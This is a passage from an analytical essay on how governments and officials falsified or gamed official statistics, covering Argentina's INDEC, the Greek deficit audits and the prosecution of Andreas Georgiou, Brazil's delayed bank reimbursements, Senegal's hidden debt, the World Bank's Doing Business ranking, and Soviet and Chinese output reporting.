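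The false index also became harder to abandon, because admitting wrongdoing would have invited lawsuits from bondholders, and the potential claims grew with every month of underpayment. The worked example has no such liability for past tampering, so the measured party can stop whenever the gain disappears.

### What delayed, exposed and ended the tampering

Secrecy rules and internal cross-checks were the only safeguards that clearly delayed the tampering. The 1968 statistics law, which set up the national statistical system, gave the technician in charge of the index grounds to withhold a list of shops, but it did not stop the government from replacing her. A military government had created INDEC, and since 1973 the office had belonged to the Economy Ministry, whose performance its figures help measure.

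By 2007 prosecutors had pieced together much of the story, and their files preserved evidence of Moreno's demands, but the tampering continued. Former staff, the press and the provincial indexes made it widely known. The useful sources were those the national government could not easily dismiss or defund, which is why the provinces and the University of Buenos Aires mattered more than the four universities that kept quiet.

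Exposure did not stop the tampering either. The IMF (2011) said its Executive Board had considered Argentina's price and GDP figures and welcomed a promise to improve them. The IMF (2012) regretted the lack of progress on the price index. On 1 February 2013 the IMF (2013) censured Argentina, the first member country it had ever censured, and gave it until 29 September to correct the figures. The economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, replied that "countries that don't follow IMF prescriptions are sanctioned", and announced a new national price index for later that year (MercoPress, *Argentina lashes back at the IMF but announces new CPI*, 2013). In December the IMF (2013) noted that Argentina had not adopted the requested measures.

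The Wilson Center credits the IMF's censure with making it harder for the government to dismiss its critics at home as political opponents. Accounts differ on when the falsification ended. Soltys counts six years of it, which would put the end in 2013, the year of the censure and of Moreno's departure. Aragão and Linsi date the end to Mauricio Macri's election as president in 2015. If the worst of it stopped in 2013, the censure may have helped, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

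The change of government in December 2015 was decisive. Macri had campaigned on a promise to make the statistics transparent, although there is no evidence that the promise won him the election. Voters could remove the government that had captured the statistics office, and the new government had good reason to publish accurate figures because most of the bad news in them would reflect on its predecessor.

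### The repair

Macri declared a national "statistical emergency" soon after taking office, and Jorge Todesca took charge of INDEC. Bevacqua returned in December 2015 as technical director, almost nine years after her removal. She lost that post on 16 February 2016, according to LatinNews, which reported that INDEC's rehabilitation was not going smoothly.

Experienced statisticians took over the main departments, and the office began to issue new data. The IMF (2016) lifted the censure on 9 November, about eleven months after the change of government. In 2018 the IMF agreed to lend Argentina $50 billion, the largest loan in the fund's history. By then INDEC was reporting high inflation, falling output and persistent poverty under the president who had restored it. The Wilson Center described its numbers as accurate by all accounts.

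INDEC's legal position changed less than its staff did. *Political power and the Argentine statistical system* argued in 2017 that only a strong institutional framework could prevent another intervention, and described reform as still "in prospect". Reuters' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026) noted that the executive still appointed INDEC's head.

### The dispute of 2026

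Marco Lavagna, the economist the Kirchner-era government had pursued, took over INDEC at the end of 2019 and stayed on when Javier Milei became president in December 2023. Milei's main achievement in office was the fall in annual inflation from 211.4 percent in 2023 to 31.5 percent in 2025. INDEC still calculated inflation from a basket of purchases drawn up in 2004, which included fax machines and video rentals but no streaming services. It had prepared a new index based on spending in 2017 and 2018, and planned to first publish it on 10 February 2026.

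Lavagna resigned on 2 February, and hours later the government shelved the new index (Buenos Aires Times, *Argentina shelves inflation revamp after statistics chief quits*, 2026). Economy Minister Luis Caputo acknowledged a disagreement over timing and said the government wanted to wait until it had brought inflation completely under control. The government had already held the index back before the October 2025 midterm elections, and an agreement with the IMF had called for it by December.

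The change in weights is a plausible reason for the delay. Electricity, gas, water and other public services make up 9.4 percent of the old index and 14.5 percent of the new one, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief's departure* (2026). A 10 percent rise in those bills therefore adds 0.94 percentage points to the old index and 1.45 to the new one. The government was raising the bills quickly as it cut subsidies. Caputo said there was "nothing to hide" and promoted INDEC's technical director, Pedro Lines, to run the office.

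The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) called the delay interference and said the new method had been ready for over a year. The delay probably was interference by Prewitt's test, described earlier, since one of his examples is denying a statistical agency up-to-date methods. But INDEC was still calculating the old index by a published method, and private economists could work out roughly what the new one would have shown. El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* reported an estimate by the consultancy Qualy that the new index would have put cumulative inflation since December 2023 at 344.3 percent, 15.5 points more than the official figure. That difference means a price level only about 3.6 percent higher after more than two and a half years. By comparison, when official inflation was 10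 percent and the true rate was nearer 25, a gap of 14 percent opened in a single year.

Other estimates differ. The think tank CEPA put the extra inflation at 11 percent, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina's INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index*. The city of Buenos Aires publishes its own index, which showed prices rising 2.9 percent in July 2026, against INDEC's national figure of 2.1 percent, according to Perfil's *Inflación* (2026). One month's gap between a city and the whole country proves little, but a persistent gap would be a warning, as it was after 2007.

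The IMF had more direct leverage than in 2013 because Argentina was now borrowing from it, but its board still released about $1 billion in May 2026. The IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) records that the directors encouraged Argentina to keep improving "the quality and dissemination of inflation data".

By September, Milei was criticising INDEC's figures himself, after its monthly measure of economic activity showed a fall from a year earlier. His spokesman, Adrián Ravier, conceded that some methods needed updating but said that changing them as an election approached could draw criticism, according to NoticiasNet's *Tras las críticas de Milei al INDEC, el Gobierno descartó cambios* (2026). Changing the inflation measure just before an election does invite suspicion, but this government had already postponed the change before one election and was now citing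 the next as a reason to wait.

The basket was still out of date in December. That month Agustín Salvia, a sociologist who studies poverty at the Catholic University of Argentina, said in La Arena's *Indec* (2026) that the problem was the failure to update the basket, and that this was no reason to dismiss INDEC as a whole. In November an opposition senator had asked for INDEC's internal documents, which might show whether its statisticians had advised against the delay. The cabinet chief, Diego Santilli, replied that the documents were not public, according to Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026). He called the existing index "robust" and gave no date for a new one.

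## External audits of public accounts: Greece, Brazil, Senegal and the World Bank

An external auditor can ask for the contracts, invoices and bank records behind a figure, whereas outsiders in Argentina mostly had to infer from other data that the official figures were false. Auditors from the European Union (EU) examined Greece's public accounts in 2004, found large errors and published them. When they returned about five years later, they found many of the same faults.

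### The Greek audit of 2004

Greece joined the euro in 2001 after reporting a deficit below the limit of 3 percent of GDP. In March 2004 the centre-right New Democracy party took power from the socialist party PASOK, accused it of having cooked the books, and invited Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, to examine them. Eurostat (2004) published its findings that November. The revisions, in percent of GDP, were as follows:

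| Year | Deficit reported in March 2004 | Revised deficit | Added by military spending | Added by social security | Added by other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Military spending and social security account for nearly all of the change for 2000 to 2002, but less than half of it for 2003. The largest item that year, at 0.9 points, was a reclassification of value-added tax receipts.

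Greece treated its purchases of fighter jets, tanks and warships as sensitive, and had argued with Eurostat for years about how to record them. It also overestimated the surplus in its social security funds because it had no reliable survey of their finances. The funds count as part of the government, so this error made the overall deficit look smaller.

Some errors were cruder. In 2003 and 2004 the state transferred money to DEKA, a company that managed its shareholdings. Eurostat discovered that the transfers appeared in DEKA's revenue but not in the state's spending. Recording only the receipt of an internal transfer lowers a government's reported deficit by the amount transferred, although no money has come in.

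BBC News' *Greece warned on false euro data* reported that the audit raised the reported deficit for 1997 to 2003 by an average of 2.1 percent of GDP and put it above the 3 percent limit every year. Greece kept its euro membership, which the false figures had helped it obtain. The finance minister, Giorgos Alogoskoufis, conceded that Greece had been over the limit when it joined, but Commission officials said its membership was not in question (DW's *Greece Admits Breaking Rules*, 2004).

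The European Commission (2004) also criticized Eurostat's own work and the whole system by which member states report their budgets. Eurostat had been raising the military and social security problems with Greece since at least 1994. The Greek Ministry of Economy and Finance (2005) nonetheless described the audit as the final settlement of long-standing questions. The statistical service remained part of that ministry, which was still responsible for the deficit the service measured. The Commission asked for stronger powers to inspect national accounts, but the member states granted only a weak version.

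### From 2 percent to 15.4

In December 2008 the Greek government forecast a deficit of 2 percent of GDP for 2009. By the middle of 2009 it had raised the forecast to 6 percent. PASOK won the election that October and announced that the deficit would probably reach 12.7 percent. The estimate rose to 13.6 percent in April 2010 and to 15.4 percent that autumn. Investors stopped lending to Greece at rates it could afford, and in May 2010 the other euro countries and the IMF agreed to rescue it with loans.

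Aragão and Linsi, who interviewed George Papaconstantinou, the PASOK finance minister who announced the revisions, think the outgoing government's 2 percent figure was largely a guess. Many other accounts treat it as a simple lie that the new government exposed. The figure was a forecast, and Eurostat checked only figures for completed years, so no auditor had examined it. Papaconstantinou named three causes of the increase: the state's poor budgeting, unbudgeted spending by the previous government in an election year, and tax revenue lost to the recession. By some estimates, the lost revenue accounts for as much as half of the revision. Papaconstantinou had good reason to blame the outgoing government for the whole amount, so his concession about the recession is fairly credible.

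But the other half of the 13.4 points, nearly 7, remains unexplained. The 2009 recession also cannot explain errors in the accounts for earlier years, such as the reported 2008 deficit, which Greece revised from 5.0 to 7.7 percent of GDP in October 2009.

Early in 2009 the Commission also warned the government, in an internal note to all the euro countries' finance ministers, that the central government's deficit would exceed 10 percent of GDP if the trend in Greece's first-quarter figures continued. A surplus in the social security funds might have made the overall deficit smaller, but the 2004 audit had shown that Greece tended to overstate that surplus. The official forecast in the middle of the year was still only 6 percent.

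Aragão and Linsi conclude that officials probably knew their forecasts were at or below the low end of what was realistic, but not how far below. That seems right for the first half of 2009, but it doesn't clear Greek governments of responsibility for their ignorance. Both main parties had held power since Eurostat first complained about the missing data, and neither had fixed the problem. Without proper surveys, ministers could choose a convenient estimate, but the audits can't show whether they neglected the surveys for that reason.

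The Commission's auditors blamed both weak methods and weak institutions. They found unclear responsibilities, missing written instructions and poor cooperation between offices, which left the figures open to "political pressures and electoral cycles". An audit of bad records can show that a published figure is wrong without establishing the right one. Later Eurostat data suggest that the 2004 audit may have overstated Greece's debt and that the 2010 audit may have understated both debt and deficit.

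### A new office and its president

In 2010 Greece replaced its statistical service with the Hellenic Statistical Authority (ELSTAT), which was legally independent of the finance ministry. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025) says that Greece's creditors had demanded accurate statistics. Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had worked at the IMF, became ELSTAT's president on 2 August 2010.

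On 10 November 2010 Georgiou sent Eurostat the revised figures, including the 15.4 percent, without first showing them to ELSTAT's seven-member board. Some members wanted a vote, but he held that European rules made the decision his alone. Eurostat accepted the figures, and the Commission still expressed full confidence in ELSTAT's data in 2017.

By then Georgiou had been under criminal investigation for almost six years. Prosecutors accused him of inflating the 2009 deficit and so harming the state. Judges cleared him of this three times, the last in 2019. Prosecutors at the Supreme Court had the first two acquittals annulled, as the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021) recounts.

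Greek politicians who had once wanted a low deficit figure now had reasons to discredit Georgiou's high one. Xafa, a former member of the IMF's staff and board, argues that both New Democracy and the left-wing party Syriza found it useful to claim that the creditors' programmes had caused the crisis. If Georgiou had inflated the deficit, the cuts Greece made in return for its loans were based on a false number. Xafa writes as Georgiou's defender, but Syriza's leader, Alexis Tsipras, did ask in a speech in December 2014, a month before he became prime minister, why ELSTAT had inflated the deficit.

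The official who had overseen the original figures also sued Georgiou for "simple slander", which under Greek law can cover true statements that damage someone's reputation. A court ruled against Georgiou in 2017, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in 2021. The Supreme Court annulled the appeal court's decision in May 2023 but sent the case back for a new hearing. Amstat News' *Greek Government Withdraws Challenge, Removing Obstacle for Georgiou* (2023) reported that the official could wait until 2041 to decide whether to request it.

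### Who decides what a statistical office publishes

The charge that led to Georgiou's criminal conviction was that he had breached his duty by releasing the figures without the board's consent, not that the figures were wrong. Two political appointees to the board had brought the case, according to *Greek supreme court rejects statistics chief’s appeal* (Hope, 2018).

In his defence, he cited the European Statistics Code of Practice, which sets standards for the EU's national statistical offices. Its indicator 1.4 gives the head of each office "the sole responsibility" for deciding on methods, standards and procedures, and on the content and timing of releases. Nobody else can veto these decisions. If a board could vote on a deficit figure, a government could control the figure by appointing a majority of the members.

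A board can guard against a loyalist president without having power over the figures, by asking how the office reached them and publishing its objections. That role matters because a loyalist president who answers to nobody can do great damage, as Argentina's experience showed. Greek law also supports the board's case, because it gave the task of compiling and publishing statistics to ELSTAT as an institution.

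A three-judge court in Athens acquitted Georgiou in December 2016. The prosecutor appealed, and on 1 August 2017 the Court of Appeal convicted him of breach of duty and gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence. It reasoned that he had intended to increase his own power and turn himself into a "quasi-one-person executive organ". It acquitted him of keeping his IMF post after his appointment and of failing to convene the board for most of a year. His lawyer called the outcome a resounding victory, comparing it to a trial over a fatal road accident that ends in a conviction for an expired driving licence (Gatopoulos, in *Former Greek Statistics Chief Convicted for Breach of Duty*). In June 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction, although its own prosecutor had asked it to annul the conviction.

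Georgiou had also asked the Supreme Court, if it doubted his reading of indicator 1.4, to consult the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law. The Supreme Court's judgment did not mention the request. In *Case of Georgiou v. Greece* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that this silence had violated his right to a fair trial. A national court of last instance may refuse to consult the EU court, but it has to explain why. The human rights court did not decide what indicator 1.4 means or whether Georgiou was innocent. It said Greece should reopen the case if he asked.

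The Greek government challenged the ruling in June 2023 and withdrew the challenge in July. The Supreme Court later agreed to reopen the case and heard it on 19 September 2025. It was by then the last open case of seven against Georgiou and his former colleagues, according to Wasserstein (2025), who wrote in Georgiou's defence as executive director of the American Statistical Association. At the hearing, a deputy prosecutor proposed annulling the conviction, saying that the court that convicted Georgiou had misinterpreted the Code. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (14 September 2026) reported that the Supreme Court had annulled the conviction.

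Georgiou won in the end, and the independent office survived. But the annulment came almost 16 years after he sent the figures and 11 years after he left office. In Tirole's model, described earlier, the principal has to pay the supervisor enough to make honesty worthwhile. Greece's creditors and the Commission benefited from Georgiou's figures and praised him for them, but he himself faced the consequences of publishing them.

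### Fines for false figures

In 2010, the Greek crisis persuaded EU governments to give Eurostat wider rights to inspect the records behind a country's figures, a step they had resisted after the first audit. Since December 2011, the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, has been able to fine a euro country up to 0.2 percent of its GDP for misreporting its deficit or debt deliberately or through serious negligence.

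The Council first used this power in July 2015, when it fined Spain 18.93 million euros because the region of Valencia had left about 1.9 billion euros of health spending out of the accounts it sent to the national statisticians. The region had done this for years, even though its own audit office warned about it annually. Spain challenged the fine, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2017.

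In May 2018 the Council fined Austria 26.82 million euros because budget officials in the state of Salzburg had borrowed money and speculated with it without properly recording the transactions. Austria's published debt had been about 1.2 billion euros too low.

These fines were small compared with what the regions had hidden. Spain paid about one cent for each euro of misreported spending, and Austria a little over two cents for each euro of misreported debt. In the worked example, a penalty that low would not deter anyone who gains more than a cent or two per hidden euro, even if auditors caught every case. The legal maximum for Spain was roughly 2 billion euros, about a hundred times what it paid. Under its rules, the Council starts from 5 percent of the misreported amount and adjusts for the circumstances. It reduced both fines because a region was at fault.

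In both cases, the Council also fined a national government for what regional officials had done. That gives national governments a reason to supervise their regions, but it is little evidence of whether ministers on the Council would heavily fine a fellow minister's government for its own actions. Inspections may deter governments more than fines do, because a government that expects Eurostat to check its invoices has less hope of hiding anything.

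### Brazil's unpaid banks

Brazil's state-owned banks paid out unemployment benefits, family allowances and subsidised credit on the government's behalf, and the treasury was supposed to reimburse them soon afterwards. From 2012 to 2014, as the economy slowed and an election approached, the treasury delayed the reimbursements and let the unpaid balances build up.

Brazil measured its deficit on a cash basis, counting money when the government paid it out. If a state bank paid 100 reais in benefits in November and the treasury reimbursed it the following March, the first year's deficit did not include the 100 reais. The official debt figure also left out what the treasury owed the banks, because the banks were technically providing a service. Under the definitions used here, this was gaming, because the calculation did not change. The unpaid balances were public, in detailed accounts that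 few people read.

Finance Minister Guido Mantega also asked the IMF to stop counting in Brazil's debt certain treasury bonds that the country's central bank held for managing the money supply. In 2012 the debt was 68.0 percent of GDP by the IMF's method and 58.7 percent by the central bank's. A well-known economics paper had recently identified 60 percent as a danger level for developing countries. Aragão and Linsi think Mantega's argument was valid. The IMF discussed it in an appendix to one of its reports but kept using its own method for its headline figures. Brazil's government could not overrule the IMF as Argentina's had overruled INDEC.

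In October 2015 the Federal Court of Auditors, which examines the government's accounts for Congress, recommended that Congress reject the 2014 accounts. It treated the delayed reimbursements as loans from state banks to the government, which Brazil's fiscal responsibility law forbids. The government's lawyers replied that earlier governments had delayed payments too. Critics answered that the earlier delays had been short and accidental, whereas these were a deliberate policy.

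At the end of December 2015 the treasury paid off the backlog, about 72 billion reais. The court's decision also made it possible to charge President Dilma Rousseff with fiscal irresponsibility, and the Senate removed her from office in August 2016. Her opponents in Congress had been looking for legal grounds to remove her since her popularity collapsed, so her removal is not good evidence of how such an offence is normally punished. At its peak the manoeuvre hid less than 0.8 percent of GDP. Nelson Barbosa, one of Rousseff's finance ministers, told Aragão and Linsi that the resulting higher interest rates, lost credibility and legal trouble were out of proportion to the amount hidden.

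### Senegal's hidden debt

Senegal's case resembles Greece's in 2004, with larger numbers. Bassirou Diomaye Faye won the presidency in March 2024, and that September his government announced that its predecessor, under Macky Sall, had understated the deficit and the debt. Senegal's fiscal transparency rules require a new government to report on the public finances and have the Court of Auditors check the report.

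Senegal's Court of Auditors published its findings in February 2025. It put government debt at the end of 2023 at 99.7 percent of GDP, not the reported 74.4 percent, and the 2023 deficit at 12.3 percent of GDP, not 4.9 percent. Officials had taken out bank loans outside the normal budget process and left them out of the debt records. An auditor who only checks whether the budget adds up cannot find such loans, because neither the loans nor the spending they pay for are in the budget.

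Sall rejected the accusations. The IMF accepted that Senegal had misreported its debt, and its mission chief for the country described the misreporting as a conscious decision. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation here than in Greece, because a ministry that signs a loan contract knows that the loan exists. The IMF itself had approved a programme of about $1.8 billion in 2023 and reviewed Senegal's progress without detecting the missing loans.

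The IMF froze its programme with Senegal after the disclosure. Under IMF rules, a country that drew money because of false figures may have to repay it early unless the Executive Board grants a waiver. By late 2025 the IMF had raised its estimate of Senegal's debt at the end of 2024 to 132 percent of GDP, which now included the debt of state companies. An IMF mission left Dakar that November without agreeing on a new programme, and Prime Minister Ousmane Sonko publicly refused to restructure the debt.

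Senegal therefore lost access to IMF money after a new government disclosed debt that the old one had hidden. The loss was hard to avoid, because a lender can't go on lending against figures it knows to be false. But the risk of losing funding gives a new government some reason to keep quiet about its predecessor's hidden debt, especially if the debt is small enough to hide a little longer.

### The Doing Business ranking

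In the last case, the World Bank measured the countries that own it. From 2003 it published *Doing Business*, which compared countries by how easily a local firm could do things such as register, get credit and pay taxes. The report eventually covered 190 economies. Governments advertised their rankings to investors, and some paid the Bank for advice on reforms that would improve their rankings.

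In 2017 a draft of the World Bank's next Doing Business report ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The Bank's management was then asking member governments for more capital, and China's support mattered. In September 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the Bank's board to investigate, reported that Chinese officials had complained about the ranking and that senior managers had pressed the staff to find a way to raise it. According to WilmerHale, the managers considered adding data from Hong Kong. The staff instead changed some of the data behind three of China's scores, and the published report ranked China 78th.

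WilmerHale found that the staff had also altered the edition published in 2019. Their changes made Saudi Arabia rank as the most improved country instead of Jordan. The Saudi government was among those that paid the Bank for advice.

WilmerHale's report implicated Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and was running the IMF by 2021. She denied acting improperly. The IMF's Executive Board kept her in the job after a review, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role. The alteration of the data was not in dispute, since the Bank had already published corrections.

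Argentina's government had seized control of the agency that measured its performance. No government had to do that at the World Bank, because the Bank's managers knew what its shareholders wanted and how valuable their support was. AI evaluators that depend on AI companies for money or access face a similar pressure.

Staff reported the changes internally in 2020, and the Bank stopped publishing the ranking that August. It abolished the ranking the day WilmerHale's findings came out. A successor, *Business Ready*, appeared in 2024 without an overall ranking of countries. This reduces the incentive to tamper, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would advise, because no government can gain seven places by having a few scores changed. Investors and researchers lost a simple way to compare countries, but the episode suggests that they had trusted it too much.

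### Which audits changed behaviour

The Brazilian treasury paid its banks within three months of the audit court's decision, while Greece took more than five years after Eurostat's report to reform its statistical office. Eurostat had found the larger problem but could only correct the figures, whereas Brazil's auditors could declare the practice illegal and Congress could remove the president for it. Greece reformed the office in 2010, when it could no longer borrow from investors and its new lenders insisted on figures they could trust.

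In these cases, the auditor's findings mattered less than whether someone who received them controlled something the government needed. Publicity alone did little, and in Brazil the auditors did not even have to discover the unpaid balances. The available penalty can also be too severe to use. The EU could hardly have expelled Greece from the euro in 2004 over a deficit of 4.6 percent, and it had no smaller penalty it was willing to use.

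The two Greek audits and the Senegalese one all followed a change of government, when new officials could blame their opponents for any problems they found. A new government may exaggerate its predecessor's faults, which is a good reason to have an outside body confirm the figures. A party that stays in power for decades has no such motive to expose a predecessor, so its auditors must wait unless they can act without an invitation, as Brazil's did.

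Lenders could make Greece create an independent statistical office, but they could not stop Greek prosecutors from pursuing its president, who had produced the reformed figures. Heads of statistical offices in other countries have probably noticed how long the case against him lasted.

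## Officials promoted on figures they report: the Soviet Union and China

The governments of Argentina, Greece and Senegal used false figures to impress voters, lenders or other governments. In the Soviet Union and China, subordinates often deceived the central government. As the principal, it judged factory managers and local officials on how much they produced, but it relied largely on what each level below it reported about its own output.

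### Soviet output targets

The Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, set the country's economic priorities. Planners turned these into production quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2010) used once-secret court and party files to study what managers did when they could not meet their quotas.

A Soviet factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary. Greatly exceeding the plan was unwise, because planners might raise the next one. In 16 fraud cases where a record of the claimed result survives, no manager reported less than 100 percent of the plan, and the median claim was 100.9 percent.

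Russians called the invented output *pripiski*, or "add-ons". A factory usually needed the enterprise buying the goods to cooperate or at least keep quiet, because the buyer would notice if they did not arrive.

In August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, reported that it had met its monthly plan, although it did not finish the work until 15 September. By the end of September it still had 44 percent of that month's tanks to build. The provincial party secretary found out and told the director to catch up quietly. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 percent for September, and four days later the minister congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition. Harrison thinks the prize probably exposed the fraud, because the workers knew they had not earned it and began to grumble.

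Unlike the supervisor in Tirole's model, the party secretary in Chelyabinsk didn't need a bribe to hide the evidence, because Moscow judged him by the same factory's results. A chain of command doesn't provide independent checks if officials at every level are rewarded for the same number.

Frauds in farming could involve whole districts. In November 1960 officials in Ovruch, in Ukraine, gave local farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms were supposed to store and deliver in the spring. The state paid the farms 340 rubles a ton. When the farms did not deliver the potatoes, they bought them back on paper at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. The farms had now met their delivery plan and the state buyers had met their sales plan. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine had 2,000 fewer tons of potatoes than the records showed.

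### How common the padding was, and who paid for it

Harrison had summaries of 59 trials from 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases that party investigators considered proven between 1943 and 1962. Where the files give the size of the fraud, it averaged about a quarter of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases. Former Soviet officials had told earlier researchers that small deceptions were everywhere and large ones were rare. The files show that large frauds did happen, but not how often, because they contain only frauds that someone detected and chose to record.

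The average party case involved five people, and the largest involved 76. Harrison found fewer medium-sized conspiracies than a smooth distribution would predict, and infers that groups of about three to five hid their frauds best. They had enough members to vouch for each other but few who might talk. The shortage of medium-sized cases is clear in the trials but weaker in the party files, so his inference is reasonable but not firm.

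The Soviet authorities punished fraud harshly at some times and neglected it at others. A secret decree of July 1946 ordered a crackdown, and in the four months from October the courts convicted 242 of the 249 people they tried. Most went to prison and four received death sentences. By June 1947, the Russian justice minister was asking permission to stop reporting on the campaign because there were so few new cases. In the party's investigations, about four in five cases ended with a transfer to another job or something milder. Harrison found no relationship between the size of a fraud and the penalty.

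The party had reasons to be lenient. Experienced managers were scarce, and superiors who had passed on the false reports did not want a trial. Punishing a manager for missing an impossible quota could also draw attention to whoever had set it. People who reported fraud often suffered retaliation from colleagues and bosses, and the distant authorities they wrote to did little to protect them.

The largest scandal began in December 1958, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, promised enormous increases, and Khrushchev publicly endorsed the promises. Officials slaughtered breeding stock, counted future deliveries as already made, and bought meat from other provinces to sell to the state a second time. Larionov shot himself when the scheme collapsed. In 1961 the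 government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting.

Harrison argues that the lies did less harm than meeting the plan honestly would have, since Riazan would have had to slaughter even more animals. He also doubts that padding greatly distorted estimates of long-run Soviet growth. Some of it only moved reported output from one month to another, and small exaggerations that persist from year to year raise the reported level of output more than its growth. But figures for individual years could be badly wrong.

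### The census that Stalin suppressed

The Soviet leadership wanted accurate figures from its factories, but not always about itself. Forced collectivization and the famine of 1932 and 1933 killed about 7 million people. In January 1934, Joseph Stalin told a party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001) gives the statisticians' own estimate as about 160.5 million. A statistician who worked for the central office at the time recalled that Stalin had added about 8 million on his own initiative and had told the head of the office that he himself knew which figure to give.

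In 1935 Stalin claimed that the population was growing by about 3 million a year. His two claims together implied a population of about 177 million when census takers counted it on 6 January 1937. Ivan Kraval', the head of the statistical administration, sent the preliminary result to Stalin and the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, on 11 February. His *Report on the Census* (1937) gave a total of 162,003,225.

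Kraval' presented this as favorably as he could without changing the total. He blamed the gap on local offices that had registered births and deaths badly, pointed out that the urban population had doubled in ten years, and compared Soviet population growth with the slower growth of England, Germany, France and the United States. Where the rural population had fallen, he mentioned rich peasants' resistance to collectivization.

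The government kept the results of the 1937 census secret. In September the party newspaper, Pravda, published an official statement accusing the census takers of "crude violations of the principles of statistical science", as James von Geldern recounts in *The Lost Census*. Kraval' was among the first census officials to be purged. During the terror of 1937 to 1939, the state executed three successive heads of the statistical administration and arrested many of their colleagues.

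A new census in 1939 counted 167.6 million people. Officials added about 3 million, partly by manipulating the census forms, and published a total of about 170.6 million. Stalin had already announced 170 million to a party congress, apparently before he had the results, and his statisticians had learned what could happen to people who contradicted him. The published total was still lower than his earlier claims implied. Time magazine reported that suppressing the first census had made foreigners doubt Soviet strength, and that Moscow had timed the new figures to counter this impression while negotiating with Britain and France.

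Later Soviet leaders used quieter methods. In 1967 Leonid Brezhnev said that life expectancy had reached 70 years. The statistical office normally calculated life expectancy over two years, and the two-year figures for 1969 to 1971 all rounded to 69. The office instead published a single-year figure, which came to 70, and then a four-year average of 69.50, which also rounds to 70. Aragão and Linsi call this exploiting the choice of method.

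Tolts reports that when infant mortality rose from 26.4 per 1,000 births in 1973 to 31.4 in 1976, the office stopped publishing the rate. It still collected the data and printed death rates in volumes marked "For official use only", which went mainly to party and government bodies. Officials with access to these volumes could therefore learn what the public could not, that more babies were dying.

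### Grain reports and famine in China

During the Great Leap Forward, the campaign for rapid growth that Chinese leader Mao Zedong began in 1958, local officials greatly exaggerated grain harvests to win praise from their superiors. The central government believed the reports and took its usual share of the harvest for the cities.

Suppose a district harvests 100 tons and the state takes 30 percent, leaving the farmers 70 tons. If the local official reports 200 tons, the state takes 60, and the farmers keep only 40. The official gets credit for the extra 100 tons. The false report also makes it harder to ask for help, because people in a district with a record harvest would seem to have enough food.

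About thirty million people died in the famine that followed. False reports were only one cause, since other policies of the Great Leap also damaged farming and food supplies. But the false reports explain how the state could take so much grain from starving people. In Riazan, false reports had partly taken the place of slaughtering animals, whereas in China they led the state to collect grain based on harvests that did not exist.

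### Growth targets and provincial GDP

China's leaders later used economic growth to judge local officials. The central government announces a national growth target each March. *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, from the Stanford research center SCCEI, reports that provinces usually set targets above the national one and cities often set theirs above their province's. Kefan Chen's *Growth at the Margin* (2025) estimates that each additional point by which a city beats its target raises its leader's chance of promotion by 9 to 10 percent.

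China's local statistical bureaus are formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS). In practice, local governments have decided the bureaus' budgets and promotions, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*. From the mid-2000s, the provinces' reported GDPs added up to about 5 percent more than national GDP. The NBS knew that local officials exaggerated their figures, so it adjusted the national total downward.

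Li Keqiang, who ran Liaoning province and later became China's premier, called GDP figures "man-made", according to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007. He said he relied instead on electricity use, rail freight and bank loans.

In a 2016 study included in Aragão and Linsi's review of the evidence, the political scientist Jeremy Wallace looked for signs of tampering by comparing GDP with electricity consumption. For each Chinese province from 2000 to 2009, he subtracted the growth of electricity consumption from the growth of reported GDP. A gap can have innocent causes, since a restaurant uses much less electricity than a steel mill to add the same amount to GDP. But the gap was about one percentage point larger in years when a province changed its governor or party secretary, when good figures mattered most to officials' careers.

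Officials might have caused some of this honestly, by spending more on services or construction before a change of leadership. Wallace found that the pattern remained after allowing for both. Electricity data can't prove that any particular province falsified its accounts, but an innocent explanation has to explain both the gap and its timing.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP management to meet or beat growth targets*, compared reported growth with its target. If nobody were aiming for the target, about as many places should narrowly miss it as narrowly beat it. They found that narrowly meeting or beating the target was about four times as common as narrowly missing it among provinces, and about five times as common among prefectures, the level of government below provinces. The provincial ratio rests on few cases; a 2014 draft of the study counted 17 narrow successes and 4 narrow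 failures. The draft also put the ratio for prefectures at almost ten. Both versions found an imbalance, but its size is less certain.

A jump at the target can come from gaming as well as tampering, because a governor who is slightly behind can order a new road and produce real growth. The 2014 draft tried to separate the two using Li's three indicators, electricity, freight and loans. The jump was mainly in the part of reported growth that these could not explain, which points to false figures. But jumps also appeared where public spending or bank lending had risen sharply.

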